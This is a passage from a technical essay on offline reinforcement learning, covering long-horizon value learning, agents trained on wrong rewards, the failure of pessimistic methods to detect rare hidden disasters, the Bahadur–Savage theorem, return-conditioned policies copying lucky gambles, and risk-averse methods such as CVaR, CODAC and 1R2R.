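The 2025 study by Park and colleagues suggests that the maze was not an isolated case. They generated up to a billion steps of data for each OGBench task, 1,000 times the usual amount. They also made the problem easier by giving the program exact positions instead of images, using test goals that resembled the data, and collecting the data with scripts that had been good enough for versions with fewer objects.

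Four standard methods, including IQL and plain copying, still could not solve all four tasks, and all of them failed completely on the task with the most cubes. Larger networks, with up to 591 million coefficients, helped on some tasks but were not enough. Ensembles and different penalties made no substantial difference. Very little data was missing here, so there was little for pessimism to compensate for.

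Park and colleagues blame the length of the tasks. They tested this on a simulated combination lock, a row of states with one correct action in each, where a wrong action sends the agent back to the start. Ordinary Q-learning passes values back one state at a time, which takes 4,096 backups for a lock with 4,096 states. A version that adds up 64 recorded rewards before bootstrapping needs only 64. Ordinary Q-learning's performance fell faster as the lock got longer, even though both versions had the same correct values to learn.

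Shortening the chain of backups also helped on the robot tasks, and the method that scaled best, SHARSA, shortens the policy's task as well. So value learning seems to be a bottleneck in long tasks, once there is enough data and the policy can represent complicated behavior.

*Horizon Reduction as Information Loss in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues that training only on fixed-length pieces of a task can make good and bad policies indistinguishable, even with unlimited data. Suppose two first moves earn the same rewards for ten steps, but only one leads to a large reward on the eleventh. A program that scores each move by the next ten rewards, without estimating later ones, gives both the same score.

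### Good behavior from wrong rewards

A high benchmark score doesn't always mean that a method has learned from the rewards. The experiments in *Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2023) replaced each true reward with zero, its negative or a random number. They covered five algorithms and about 16,000 trained agents. On several Hopper datasets, agents trained on wrong rewards did better than both the behavior policy and agents trained only to copy the data, and sometimes better than agents trained on the true rewards.

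Pessimism and a bias in the data together explain this result. Hopper episodes stop when the robot falls, so the only way to remain within the recorded states for long is to stay upright. Suppose an episode can last 1,000 steps, every recorded step earns 0, and the program counts each step outside the data as −1. A robot that falls after 20 steps scores −980, because the remaining 980 steps count as outside the data, and one that never falls scores 0. The program therefore learns to stay upright even though the recorded rewards contain no information. In one of the datasets, the true score was almost proportional to the length of the episode, so staying upright also meant hopping well.

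Reversed rewards can give the same result. Suppose upright hopping earns −1 per step and each step outside the data counts as −2. Over 1,000 steps, staying up scores −1,000, while falling after 20 steps scores −1,980. But this depends on how the program treats the fall. The wrong-reward experiments on these robots removed the recorded steps that ended an episode. With those steps included, the program could learn that nothing more happens after a fall, and falling early would score −20, which is better than staying up.

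The paper proves that a sufficiently pessimistic algorithm approximately solves

$$\max_{\pi}\; V_{\tilde r}^{\pi} \quad \text{such that } \pi \text{ stays within the data}$$

where *r̃* is the reward in the dataset, right or wrong. The data must cover the best policy. If every policy that stays within the data also does well on the true reward, then the wrong reward does little harm. The paper calls this *positive data bias*.

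The effect disappears without that bias. The halfcheetah robot's episodes all last 1,000 steps, so the data cover both good and bad running. With wrong rewards, the algorithms did no better than copying the data in most cases. They also did worse with wrong rewards than with true ones on Hopper and walker data from many different policies. These data contain several ways to stay upright. CQL with wrong rewards failed almost completely on the walker's non-expert data.

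The paper recommends training every new method on wrong rewards too, to find out how much of its score comes from the data. It proposes measuring the bias as

$$\frac{J^*}{J^* - \min(J_{\text{zero}},\, J_{\text{random}},\, J_{\text{negative}})}$$

where J\* is the best possible score and the other three are the scores after training on each kind of wrong reward. If the best score is 100 and the worst of the three is 80, the measure is 5. If the worst is 0, it is 1.

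Collecting varied data helps when the rewards are accurate, as they were in the 2024 experiments by Park and colleagues. If the rewards are unreliable, narrow data from competent people may be safer because they leave the learned policy fewer ways to go wrong.

The bias can also favor behavior the user doesn't want. Suppose a hospital's records stop, with no outcome recorded, when patients recover enough to move to another ward. The longest records then belong to patients who stayed ill, so a pessimistic program is biased toward keeping patients in that condition. *Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning* warns that with such data even correct rewards would not produce the right behavior.

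### What pessimism gives up

In the two-drug record, the old drug had the higher lower bound. If 90% of patients continued to recover on the new drug, its lower bound would exceed the old drug's after 91 patients. But the pessimistic policy gives everyone the old drug. If all later data come from that policy, the new drug's record stays at ten patients and the policy never changes.

Rare records are often the valuable ones. In their 2021 work on mixed datasets, Zhang and colleagues give the example of advertising data, where purchases are much rarer than clicks. They object to treating a rare action like an untried one, since there is at least some evidence about the rare action. They also found that CQL performed worse as expert data became rarer, which fits this objection.

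Methods that learn only from recorded actions can miss good actions between them. Suppose doctors have given doses of 0.2 and 0.8, and the best dose is 0.5. If IQL's policy can represent the two doses separately, it will choose one of them. A method that maximizes Q-values directly, with a penalty for departing from the recorded actions, could find 0.5 if its Q-values there are accurate.

Pessimism can also slow learning after deployment, which is the problem Cal-QL addresses. The PARS experiments compared several methods after 300,000 steps of online training. One of them, RLPD, skips offline training and starts learning online with access to the old data.

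| Method | Mazes (8 datasets) | Robot hand (4) | Walking robots (9) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CQL | 68.7 | −0.8 | 64.1 |
| Cal-QL | 64.8 | −0.5 | 66.3 |
| RLPD | 78.4 | 102.5 | 96.2 |
| PARS | 95.2 | 113.2 | 111.6 |

RLPD, which has no offline training phase, beat CQL and Cal-QL in all three groups, so offline training seems to have left those two methods worse off than none would have. But the comparison may be unfair to Cal-QL. It averaged 84 on six mazes in the PARS experiments, while Tarasov and colleagues list its average on the same mazes as 97. Nakamoto and colleagues also reported a score of 99 for it on a pen task.

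### More selective pessimism

PARS is designed to lower Q-values only outside the range of the recorded actions, where extrapolation is most dangerous. It modifies TD3+BC in two main ways.

The first is a penalty on *infeasible actions*, which the robot could not perform in any state. If a joint accepts forces between −1 and 1, PARS might train the network to give the lowest possible value to forces between 100 and 200. This pulls the Q-values down as actions move away from the data, with little effect on the actions the robot can take. Placing the penalized actions closer to the real limits worsened performance.

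The second change multiplies all rewards by a constant while using layer normalization. The network has to fit larger differences in value between similar actions, so it learns to distinguish them more finely. Raising the value of a recorded action then has less effect on actions outside the data. Larger rewards didn't help in this way without layer normalization.

On the two largest mazes, PARS scored 66 and 51 offline, while the best of the ten older methods scored 22 and 14. Some methods designed for reaching goals came closer, and two of them beat PARS on the second maze, with 53 and 55. Applying only the reward scaling and layer normalization to IQL raised its score on the first maze from 13 to 37. The infeasible-action penalty added almost nothing, as expected, because IQL doesn't evaluate unrecorded actions during training.

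The 2026 auxiliary-policy method by Zhang and colleagues reduces pessimism over time. It shifts the training actions by an amount that gradually shrinks to zero, on the assumption that a policy needs less caution as it improves. It uses the same strength of uncertainty penalty in every test environment, which leaves one less setting to tune.

Neither of PARS's two changes accounts for how many records support an action. In the 21-arm bandit, every arm is feasible and recorded, so an arm with one lucky sample would still look best. PARS has to rely on its copying term and small ensemble to guard against that.

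## Does pessimism notice a rare disaster behind a well-sampled action?

Pessimistic methods respond to signs that the data barely cover an action. When an action is well sampled and only its rare disaster is missing, the data show no such sign.

In this invented example, a program chooses between two actions in a bandit. Action A always gives a reward of 0.5. Action B gives a reward of 1, except that once in 1,000 tries, on average, it gives −2,000. B's true average reward is 0.999 × 1 − 0.001 × 2,000, or about −1.0, so A is better by about 1.5 per try.

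The dataset contains 500 records of each action. The probability that B never loses in 500 tries is 0.999⁵⁰⁰, or about 61%. B's record is then *clean*, with 500 payments of 1, and a greedy program picks B. In the other 39% of datasets, even a single loss brings B's average down to −3.0, and the program picks A. The greedy program's choice earns an average of −0.41 per try across all datasets. Copying the behavior policy, which used the two actions equally often, would earn −0.25.

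### Applying the remedies to a clean record

A lower confidence bound needs only one side of Hoeffding's inequality, so ln(1/δ) replaces the ln(2/δ) of the two-drug example. With 500 records for each action and δ = 0.05, the margin is 0.055 for rewards between 0 and 1. The bounds are 0.445 for A and 0.945 for B, so pessimism chooses B. Because both actions have the same number of records, pessimism subtracts the same margin from both averages and can't change which is higher. The supposed 95% bound on B is above B's true average in every clean dataset, so it is correct only 39% of the time.

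Ensembles also favor B. If ten tables of values train on the clean record, all ten estimate B at 1, and the spread is zero. Giving each table a different random sample of the records doesn't help, since every sample contains only ones. An uncertainty formula based on counts, such as 1/√(*n* + λ), gives A and B the same deduction. MOPO's deduction can include randomness in the outcomes, but a network that learns the standard deviation from 500 identical rewards will estimate it at close to zero.

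CQL's penalty depends on an action's share of the data, and B makes up half of it. With α at 0.1, the values settle at 0.522 for A and 0.978 for B. A larger α narrows the gap but can't reverse it. When the two actions are equally common, the penalty lowers B only because B has the higher value, so it disappears as their values become equal.

Behavior constraints permit B for the same reason. BCQ with ten candidates picks B unless all ten are A, which happens about once in 1,000 draws. A KL penalty with α = 0.1 gives B a probability of 99.3%, and so does IQL with *w* = 10. SPIBB picks B every time if it requires 500 records or fewer. Much stricter constraints reduce the damage, but only by keeping the policy close to the data's even split. If B had made up 90% of the data, a strict constraint would keep the policy near 90% B.

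Some pessimistic methods deduct more when outcomes vary more. *Policy learning "without" overlap* (Jin, Ren and colleagues, 2022) subtracts an amount based on the estimated variance of each policy's value estimate. The true standard deviation of B's reward is about 63, so a deduction of three standard errors would be about 8.5, more than enough to reject B. But the recorded rewards don't vary for either action, so with equal shares of the data, A and B get the same deduction.

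The same paper assumes rewards between 0 and 1, calls the assumption standard, and notes that normalization can ensure the upper limit. But normalizing correctly requires knowing the worst possible reward. If we map −2,000 to 0 and 1 to 1, A's reward becomes 0.99975 and B's usual reward becomes 1. The difference is 0.00025, far smaller than the margin of 0.055.

Cutting off extreme rewards to force them into range would be worse. Replacing every reward below 0 with 0 turns a loss of 2,000 into a 0, so B's average with one recorded loss becomes 0.998. The program would then pick B even in the datasets that include the loss.

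### What if the program allows for a loss of 2,000?

Suppose we tell the program that either action could lose as much as 2,000. The possible rewards then span 2,001 points instead of one, and Hoeffding's margin grows in proportion, to about 109.5. The lower bounds are −109.0 for A and −108.5 for B. Both are now valid, and the program still chooses B because its bound is higher.

With margins this large, recorded rewards hardly affect the choice. If the dataset contained 505 records of A instead of 500, A's bound would rise to −108.48, just above B's −108.52, and the program would pick A. The five extra records would outweigh the difference in recorded rewards. A program with such margins mostly picks whichever action is more common in the data, so it behaves much like one that copies the behavior policy.

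Hoeffding's inequality is also much looser than it needs to be for a clean record. Let *q* be the true probability that B pays less than 1. Since B can't pay less than −2,000, its average is at least

$$1 - 2001\,q$$

A clean record of *n* tries has probability (1 − *q*)ⁿ. If *q* is so large that this is below 5%, we can reject it at the 95% level, which leaves

$$q \;\le\; 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \;\approx\; \frac{3}{n}$$

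With 500 records, *q* could be as high as 0.6%, and the lower bound on B is about −11.0. The same calculation gives −11.5 for A. The tighter bound doesn't change the order either, because the program still treats both actions as equally capable of a disaster.

Information about A from outside the record does change the result. If the program is told that A always pays 0.5, for example because a contract fixes the payment, A scores 0.5 and B scores −11.0. The program can't infer this from the record, because 500 identical payments look equally safe whether each is 0.5 or 1.

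| Rule, applied to a clean record | Score for A | Score for B | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Observed average | 0.5 | 1 | B |
| Hoeffding, rewards between 0 and 1 | 0.445 | 0.945 | B |
| Lowest of ten tables | 0.5 | 1 | B |
| CQL, α = 0.1 | 0.522 | 0.978 | B |
| Hoeffding, either action could lose 2,000 | −109.0 | −108.5 | B |
| Clean-record bound, either could lose 2,000 | −11.5 | −11.0 | B |
| Clean-record bound, A known to be safe | 0.5 | −11.0 | A |

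The result in the last row doesn't require certainty that A is safe. If the program assumes that A could lose at most 1,900 and B at most 2,000, A's clean-record bound is −10.85 and B's is −10.95, so the program chooses A. With 500 records, the choice depends mostly on which worst cases somebody assumed before looking at the data.

### How many clean records would be enough?

B's average, 1 − 2,001*q*, is positive only if *q* is below 1 in 2,001. With the clean-record bound, ruling out a larger *q* at the 95% level takes about 6,000 clean records, and showing that B beats a safe 0.5 takes about 12,000. With Hoeffding's inequality, it would take about 6 million just to show that B's average is positive.

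The real B would rarely pass this test. Its chance of going 6,000 tries without a loss is about 0.25%, so if a program required 6,000 records without a loss, one would nearly always appear in the data first.

The number of clean records required is roughly three times the ratio of the worst possible loss to the usual payment, so an action that pays 1 and could lose 2 million needs about 6 million. The program can't infer the worst possible loss from the record, because 500 payments of 1 are equally consistent with a worst loss of 2,000, 2 million or nothing.

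A prior belief about the loss rate, like the one that Smith and Winkler recommend for the optimizer's curse, gives a less demanding answer. Suppose every possible rate of losing 2,000 is equally plausible at the start. After *n* clean records, Laplace's rule of succession puts the chance of a loss on the next try at 1/(*n* + 2). B's expected reward is then about −3 after 500 clean records and turns positive after about 2,000. The result depends on the prior, so someone who initially thought losses were very rare would accept B sooner. The program must also use the prior for B alone. If it applies the same prior to A, A's estimate is about −3.5, and B again has the higher estimate.

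### The Bahadur–Savage theorem

Bahadur and Savage (1956) showed in *The nonexistence of certain statistical procedures in nonparametric problems* that if nobody can put a limit on the worst possible loss, no amount of data can give a useful confidence interval for the average loss.

*Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) states a version of the theorem for outcomes with no upper or lower limit. Suppose a procedure uses *n* independent outcomes to produce a set of numbers that contains the true average with probability at least 1 − α for every distribution with a finite average. Then for every such distribution and every number *y*, the set contains *y* with probability at least 1 − α. A valid 95% interval for an action that always gives a reward of 1 must therefore contain −1,000 with probability at least 95%. Because the same holds for every other number, the interval's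 expected length is infinite.

The proof changes a distribution slightly in a way that the data almost never reveal. Start with a distribution P with average μ, and mix in a very small chance ε of an extreme outcome *y′*. The new average is

$$(1-\varepsilon)\,\mu + \varepsilon\, y'$$

However small ε is, we can give this any value by making *y′* extreme enough. But the chance that *n* records contain the new outcome is at most *n*ε, so the two distributions nearly always produce the same data.

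This rules out a lower bound, as an example with two actions shows. The safe action always pays 1. The risky action also pays 1, except that it loses 1.001 billion once in a million tries, so its average is −1,000. A valid 95% lower bound for the risky action must be at or below −1,000 in at least 95% of its datasets. But 99.95% of its 500-record datasets don't include the loss, which makes them identical to datasets from the safe action. The bound for the safe action must therefore also be at or below −1,000 at least 94.95% of the time.

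We can make the loss ten times rarer and about ten times larger. The average stays at −1,000, and the 94.95% rises to 94.995%. Repeating this brings the probability as close to 95% as we like, and the same argument works for any other number in place of −1,000. The lower bound for a perfectly safe action must therefore be minus infinity with probability at least 95%.

This half of the argument assumes only that rewards have no lower bound. Capping rewards at 1 wouldn't help, because the extreme outcome is always a loss. Chen (2023), in *Notes on The Nonexistence of Certain Statistical Procedures in Nonparametric Problems*, sets out the mirrored result that outcomes known only to be non-negative allow no useful *upper* bound on their average. Flipping the sign turns non-negative costs into rewards with no lower bound.

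According to a corollary in Chen's notes, if a procedure always reports a finite lower bound for even one distribution, there are other distributions for which its chance of being correct is as close to zero as we like. This applies to any program that always subtracts a finite deduction from a finite average. Its stated confidence is therefore meaningless unless we assume something about how large losses can be.

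With enough data, the sample average converges to the true average for any single distribution whose average is finite, but how much data is enough depends on the distribution, which the program doesn't know. If B had a million records instead of 500, but its loss were 2,000 times rarer and 2,000 times larger, its true average would still be about −1.0, and there would still be a 61% chance that none of the records showed the loss.

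Another objection is that real losses are never infinite. A hospital can't lose more patients than it has, and a limited company can't lose more than it owns. A limit of this kind makes a valid lower bound possible, and it was the only assumption in the 6,000-record calculation. But if the largest possible loss is the whole company, the number of clean records needed may be far more than anyone will collect.

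Statisticians still work within this limit. *Finite-sample nonparametric mean tests* (2026) describes one group of methods whose guarantees depend on a known range, a bound on the variance, or a condition on the tails. Its own model makes none of these three assumptions but still assumes that outcomes can't be negative, which for rewards would mean that none could fall below zero.

### Where pessimism helps

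Whether pessimism protects against a rare disaster depends on how many records the action has and whether the loss is among them.

| | Loss missing from the data | Loss in the data |
|---|---|---|
| **Few records of the action** | Pessimism can prevent the choice | The average is already very low |
| **Many records of the action** | Pessimism doesn't help | The average is enough |

Pessimism makes a difference only in the top left cell, and even there its protection can end quickly. We can see this by keeping A's 500 records and varying the number for B, using the Hoeffding margin for rewards between 0 and 1.

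| Records of B | Greedy program picks B | Pessimistic program picks B |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 99.6% | 0% |
| 5 | 99.5% | 99.5% |
| 50 | 95% | 95% |
| 500 | 61% | 61% |
| 3,000 | 5% | 5% |

With four records, B's lower bound is 0.39, below A's 0.445, so the program avoids B even though none of those records shows the loss. A fifth clean record raises the bound to 0.453, and the program switches to B. From then on, pessimism no longer changes the program's choice, yet it takes about 700 records of B to have a better-than-even chance of seeing the loss. A larger deduction of 3/√*n* would only delay the switch until B had 23 clean records.

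Having few records of an action can be a better warning than this example suggests, because people often avoid actions they know are dangerous. A policy that stays near a careful driver's log, for example, won't steer into a wall, because the driver avoided doing so. There is no such warning about B, which the people who produced the data chose half the time, perhaps because they had never seen it lose.

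If the action has few records and one of them is the loss, pessimism is unnecessary and can be harmful. Suppose action C usually returns 5 but has the same chance of losing 2,000, so its true average is about 3.0, much better than A's. If the loss is among C's first ten records, the recorded average is −195.5. A greedy program will reject C, and a pessimistic one will need even more data before choosing it.

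When there are many records and the loss is among them, the average alone is usually good enough. With one loss in 500 records, B's average is −3.0, which is below the true −1.0 but still leads to the right choice. More records bring the average closer to the true value.

In the remaining case, hidden tail exposure, the data contain many records of B but no loss. B then has a high average and a small deduction, the combination pessimism favors.

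### Logs that leave out disasters

More records eventually reveal B's loss, but only if the data include it. If the system records each try only after it finishes, a disaster that destroys the system first leaves no record. An analyst who drops incomplete cases can also remove the ones that ended in disaster. This is usually called survivorship bias.

If the log omits every disaster, B's record stays clean however many records are collected. After a million records, the clean-record bound puts B's average at 0.994 or higher, even though the program allowed for a loss of 2,000. The bound is calculated from the probability of seeing no losses, which in such a log is 1 whatever the true loss rate.

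Even with unlimited data, B looks better than A if about three-quarters of B's disasters are missing from the log. If 80% are missing, B's average in the log is 0.6 instead of −1.0. The log still contains plenty of disasters, so anyone looking through it would think they were rare and wouldn't suspect that most had been left out.

For pessimistic value iteration, Jin and colleagues require that the rewards recorded in the data follow the environment's true probabilities. The data can violate this condition when disasters are missing from it, just as it can under confounding.

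The lack of recorded falls did no such harm in the Hopper experiments with wrong rewards, because falling led to states outside the data. B is different because it leads to the missing outcome only once in 1,000 times, and the other 999 outcomes are ordinary and well recorded. A program can avoid the missing outcome only by avoiding B, and nothing in the log links B to that outcome.

An independent count of disasters would help. If an insurer's accounts show 100 large claims paid but its policy database shows 20, the insurer can correct the loss rate or at least stop relying on the database.

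### Policies that copy lucky gambles

Some methods can choose B even when the data contain all its losses. A *return-conditioned* policy treats decision-making as prediction. It learns which actions the records show in a given state when the total reward turned out to be some number R:

$$\pi(a \mid s, R)$$

At deployment, the user asks for a high R and the policy produces the actions that preceded it in the data. Decision Transformer, an example from 2021, became popular partly because it is simple to train and did well on standard benchmarks.

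In a dataset with a million records of each action, about 1,000 of B's records show the loss, and B's average reward is close to −1.0. But if the user asks for a reward of 1, the policy selects B every time, because it learns that choice only from records where the reward was 1, and none of those are records of A. The thousand losses therefore have no effect. If the user asks for 0.5, the policy picks A.

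Paster, McIlraith and Ba (2022), in *You Can't Count on Luck*, demonstrated this with a small gambling task. One of three actions always earns 1 and the other two are gambles that lose on average. The behavior policy chose each action a third of the time. One of the gambles earns 1 half the time but averages −2.5. Among the records with a reward of 1, a third are therefore lucky results from that gamble and two-thirds are from the safe action. A policy that copies these proportions earns

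$$\tfrac13 \times (-2.5) + \tfrac23 \times 1 \approx -0.17$$

More data doesn't improve this, because the proportions stay the same.

They trained Decision Transformer on 100,000 steps of random play and chose the requested return that gave the best result. It earned −0.02 on average, while CQL earned 1.0, the highest average any policy can achieve. CQL's advantage probably has little to do with its pessimism. CQL estimates each action's average reward, and the data contained plenty of losing gambles, so a greedy method that used those averages without pessimism should also have picked the safe action.

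Paster and colleagues proved that a policy asked for a goal can reliably achieve it only if the environment behaves the same way in the records that achieved that goal as it does in general. A request for a reward of 1 fails this test for B, because B never loses in the records that earned a reward of 1 but loses once in 1,000 tries overall.

Their remedy, ESPER, replaces the return of each record with an average over similar behavior. It works in three steps:

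1. A network sorts the records into groups. It gets credit if a group helps predict the actions, and a penalty if the group helps a second network predict how the environment will respond. This discourages the network from putting lucky and unlucky results in separate groups.
2. Another network estimates the average return in each group.
3. The policy learns to predict actions from the state and this average.

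In the A and B example, ESPER would ideally put all records of B in one group, with an average of about −1.0 in the large dataset. Asked for the best available average, 0.5, it would then pick A. With 500 records of B and no disaster among them, B's group would average 1, and ESPER would pick B like all the other methods.

ESPER earned 1.0 in the gambling task. Paster and colleagues also tested it on Connect Four against an opponent that sometimes makes mistakes, and on a simplified version of the number puzzle 2048. ESPER scored 0.99 on Connect Four and 0.81 on 2048, while CQL scored 0.61 and 0.70. Decision Transformer scored 0.57 on 2048, and training it on all 5 million recorded steps instead of 5% of them didn't improve its score. Decision Transformer's Connect Four result is unclear, because its score in the results table is 0.8 but the limit given in the text is 0.2. Paster and colleagues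 ran only three random seeds and built all three tasks themselves, so the results show that the failure exists but not how common it is.

Paster and colleagues explain why earlier tests missed the problem. Most benchmarks for offline reinforcement learning, including the simulated robots and Atari games, are deterministic or nearly so. Repeating the actions that once earned a high reward therefore earns it again, and there are no lucky gambles to copy. Common actions are also unlikely to carry a small risk of disaster, so high scores are no evidence that a method would avoid such a risk.

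## Can pessimism be extended to cover tail risk?

Pessimistic methods lower an action's estimated value when data on it are scarce, so the deduction shrinks as records accumulate. Aversion to bad outcomes doesn't depend on the number of records. Action C from the previous section usually returns 5 but loses 2,000 once in 1,000 tries. With enough records of C, a pessimistic program picks it for its average of about 3.0. Someone who couldn't survive a loss of 2,000 would still prefer action A, which always returns 0.5.

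Pessimism penalizes epistemic uncertainty, while risk aversion penalizes aleatoric uncertainty. Several offline methods do both. They can reject action C if its loss appears in the data. Action B is harder to reject because its loss is equally rare but doesn't appear in the data, which contain only 500 payments of 1 for B.

### Averaging the worst cases

The measure these methods use most is *conditional value at risk* (CVaR), the average outcome within a stated worst fraction α of cases:

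$$\text{CVaR}_\alpha(Z) = \frac{1}{\alpha}\int_0^{\alpha} F_Z^{-1}(\tau)\, d\tau$$

Z is the total reward, and F⁻¹(τ) is its τ-quantile, the value that separates the worst fraction τ of outcomes from the rest. Suppose ten runs of a policy earn −40, 2, 5, 5, 6, 7, 8, 8, 9 and 10. The average is 2, but the CVaR at α = 0.2 is −19, the average of the worst two runs. At α = 1, CVaR is the ordinary average.

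The worst 1% of C's cases consists of the loss, which has a probability of 0.1%, and ordinary returns of 5 for the other 0.9%. C's CVaR at the 1% level is therefore (0.001 × (−2,000) + 0.009 × 5) / 0.01, or −195.5. A's CVaR is 0.5 at every level, so a program that was given both distributions and maximized CVaR would pick A.

### Learning a distribution instead of an average

A Q-value is an average, so it doesn't show how bad the worst 10% of outcomes are. In *Risk-Averse Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Armengol Urpí, Curi and Krause (2021) therefore trained a network to predict the τ-quantile of the total reward from a state, an action and a number τ. At τ = 0.1, training penalizes an overestimate nine times as heavily as an equally large underestimate, which pushes the prediction down to the level that only a tenth of outcomes fall below.

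The O-RAAC method averages quantiles with τ between 0 and 0.1 and looks for actions that make this average high. It guards against missing data separately, by imitating recorded actions and shifting them slightly, as BCQ does.

In one test, a simulated running robot lost 70 points with probability 0.1 at every step on which it exceeded a speed limit. On medium-quality data, O-RAAC averaged 214 in its worst 10% of episodes and 331 overall. A risk-neutral version of the same design averaged 66 in its worst episodes and 341 overall, and the policy that produced the data averaged 9 and 344. O-RAAC therefore did far better than the risk-neutral version in bad episodes, with an overall average only about 3% lower. Without its imitation component, O-RAAC averaged −55 in its worst episodes and −52 overall, so risk aversion alone did not protect against missing data.

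The penalty that Armengol Urpí and colleagues describe as a model of a rare but catastrophic breakdown isn't rare in the data. A robot that spends 20 steps above the speed limit has an 88% chance of at least one penalty.

Ma, Jayaraman and Bastani (2021), in *Conservative Offline Distributional Reinforcement Learning*, combined the same kind of network with CQL's penalty instead of imitation. When a program keeps its values in a table, each update of their method, CODAC, lowers every quantile by the same amount:

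$$\tilde F^{-1}(\tau) = \hat F^{-1}(\tau) - c(s,a)$$

Like CQL's deduction, *c* is larger for actions that are rare in the data. If the penalty is strong enough, with high probability every estimated quantile is no higher than the true one, and the estimated CVaR is therefore no higher than the true CVaR.

Ma and colleagues tested CODAC on a task in which a simulated point has to reach a goal, and a shortcut through a marked region occasionally triggers a large penalty. A risk-neutral agent produced the data. In its worst 10% of episodes, CODAC's average return was −14.7, compared with −43.4 for CQL and −64.1 for O-RAAC. CODAC never entered the region, even though no policy in the data had avoided it. O-RAAC presumably did worse because its imitation component kept it close to the risk-neutral behavior in the data. CODAC also had the best average return over all episodes, −6.1 compared with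 −7.5 for CQL.

The ranking depends on the data. On medium-quality data from a running robot with random damage, O-RAAC's CVaR was 91 and CODAC's was −27. Maximizing CVaR directly can also make training unstable. On one walker dataset, the version of CODAC that maximized CVaR reached a CVaR of 902, while a version that maximized average return reached 1,159.

### One mechanism for both risks

Rigter, Lacerda and Hawes (2022), in *One Risk to Rule Them All*, argued that a single mechanism can handle missing data and random outcomes together. Like MOPO, their method, 1R2R, trains a policy in a simulator made up of an ensemble of networks. Each simulated step works as follows:

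1. The current policy chooses an action.
2. The program draws a set of possible next states from the ensemble.
3. It makes the states with low estimated values more likely. With 20 candidates and α = 0.1, it would continue from one of the worst two.
4. It adds the step to the training data and goes on from there.

The candidates vary widely if the environment is random or if the networks disagree, and the worst of them are then very bad. The policy learns to avoid the action in both cases. Rigter and colleagues worked out the size of the effect for normally distributed predictions:

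$$\text{CVaR}_\alpha = V(\mu_0) - \frac{|K|\sqrt{\sigma_E^2+\sigma_A^2}}{\alpha\sqrt{2\pi}}\; e^{-\frac12\left(\Phi^{-1}(\alpha)\right)^2}$$

V(μ₀) is the value of the average predicted state, K is how fast the value changes with the state, and Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. σ_E measures how much the networks disagree, and σ_A measures the randomness in the outcome. At α = 0.1 and K = 1, the deduction is 1.755 times √(σ_E² + σ_A²), or 8.8 if σ_A is 3 and σ_E is 4. Unlimited data would reduce σ_E to zero but still leave a deduction of 5.3.

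1R2R was tested on two tasks with random outcomes. In one, the program has to convert 100 units of a currency before a deadline while the exchange rate fluctuates. In the other, it sets the doses of two HIV drugs whose effectiveness varies. RAMBO is another method with a pessimistic learned simulator, but it isn't designed to avoid the risk from random outcomes.

| Method | Currency, worst 10% | Currency, average | HIV, worst 10% | HIV, average |
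|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1R2R | 64.0 | 78.8 | 53.9 | 73.5 |
| 1R2R without risk aversion | 31.4 | 99.7 | 41.2 | 56.7 |
| CODAC | 67.6 | 74.0 | 26.7 | 59.9 |
| RAMBO | 28.7 | 99.6 | 52.5 | 73.3 |
| CQL | 41.7 | 89.4 | 27.2 | 63.5 |
| TD3+BC | 27.0 | 100.4 | 35.8 | 70.5 |

On the currency task, 1R2R earned about a fifth less than TD3+BC on average but more than twice as much in the worst 10% of runs. The HIV result is weaker evidence for risk aversion. RAMBO did almost as well there, so distrust of the simulator may explain most of 1R2R's advantage. Rigter and colleagues also chose every method's settings by running policies in the real environment.

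1R2R applies CVaR at every step, which is stricter than applying it once to the total. Suppose each of two independent steps has a 10% chance of losing 10. Averaging the worst 10% of outcomes at each step gives −10 per step, or −20 altogether. The worst 10% of totals average −11, because the chance of losing twice is only 1%.

### A guarantee for many risk measures

None of these three methods has a general bound on how far the learned policy falls short of the best one. Wan, Li and Wu (2026), in *Pessimistic Risk-Aware Policy Learning in Contextual Bandits*, proved such a bound for problems where patients or customers differ but each receives only one action.

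They work with the cumulative distribution F(*t*), the probability that the reward is at most *t*. Their result covers any risk measure ρ that changes by a limited amount when this distribution changes:

$$|\rho(F_1)-\rho(F_2)| \;\le\; L\,\sup_t |F_1(t)-F_2(t)|$$

If rewards lie between 0 and *D*, the class includes the average, the variance, CVaR and several other measures. L is *D* for the average and *D*/α for the CVaR of the worst fraction α. (The CVaR formula in their appendix averages the highest outcomes, which would be the best ones for a reward, but the version for the lowest outcomes has the same constant.)

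The algorithm estimates each policy's reward distribution by reweighting the records, and calculates a bound R(π) on the largest gap between the estimated and true distributions. It then picks the policy with the highest

$$\hat\rho_\pi - L\,R(\pi)$$

The theory section's argument for pessimism then limits the loss to 2L·R(π\*), where π\* is the best policy. If the behavior policy would never take a policy's action for some patients, the algorithm can assume the worst possible reward for them, so a few such patients don't rule the policy out.

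If the data cover the best policy, the loss shrinks in proportion to 1/√*n*, apart from logarithmic factors, as it does for average rewards. Wan and colleagues conclude that risk aversion makes learning no harder statistically, which is true of the rate but not of the constant. For CVaR at 1%, L is 100 times as large as for the average, so reaching the same bound takes about 10,000 times as many records.

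They also argue that no algorithm can achieve a better rate. One step of the argument assumes that, for every reward level, the best policy is less likely to fall below it. A policy can have the best CVaR without meeting this condition, since a safe action can have a better CVaR than a gamble and still miss the gamble's highest rewards. The step holds if rewards can only be 0 or 1.

The guarantee requires knowing how likely the behavior policy was to choose each action, which a hospital would have to estimate. It also requires bounded rewards. If losses have no limit, the bounds on the distribution still hold, but no finite L exists for CVaR or the average, as we would expect from the Bahadur–Savage theorem.

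### Five hundred good outcomes

The worst 1% of B's 500 recorded outcomes is five payments of 1, so B's CVaR calculated from the record is 1, compared with 0.5 for A. A program that maximizes the calculated CVaR therefore picks B, even though B's true CVaR at that level is −199.1.

A smaller α or a different measure wouldn't help. Rigter and colleagues point out that every *coherent* risk measure, a large class that includes CVaR, equals the lowest average possible when the outcomes are reweighted within certain limits. CVaR at 1%, for example, lets each outcome count up to 100 times as much as usual. But if every recorded outcome is 1, the average is still 1 however they are reweighted.

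O-RAAC's network would learn a reward of 1 at every quantile. CODAC would shift the whole distribution down without giving it a tail. Like CQL's penalty, this shift can't reverse the order of two equally common actions. CODAC's guarantee doesn't apply because it assumes that the probability density of the total reward stays above some positive number across the whole range, and B's reward is never between −2,000 and 1. 1R2R would miss the loss for the same reasons as MOPO and the other ensemble methods in the previous section.

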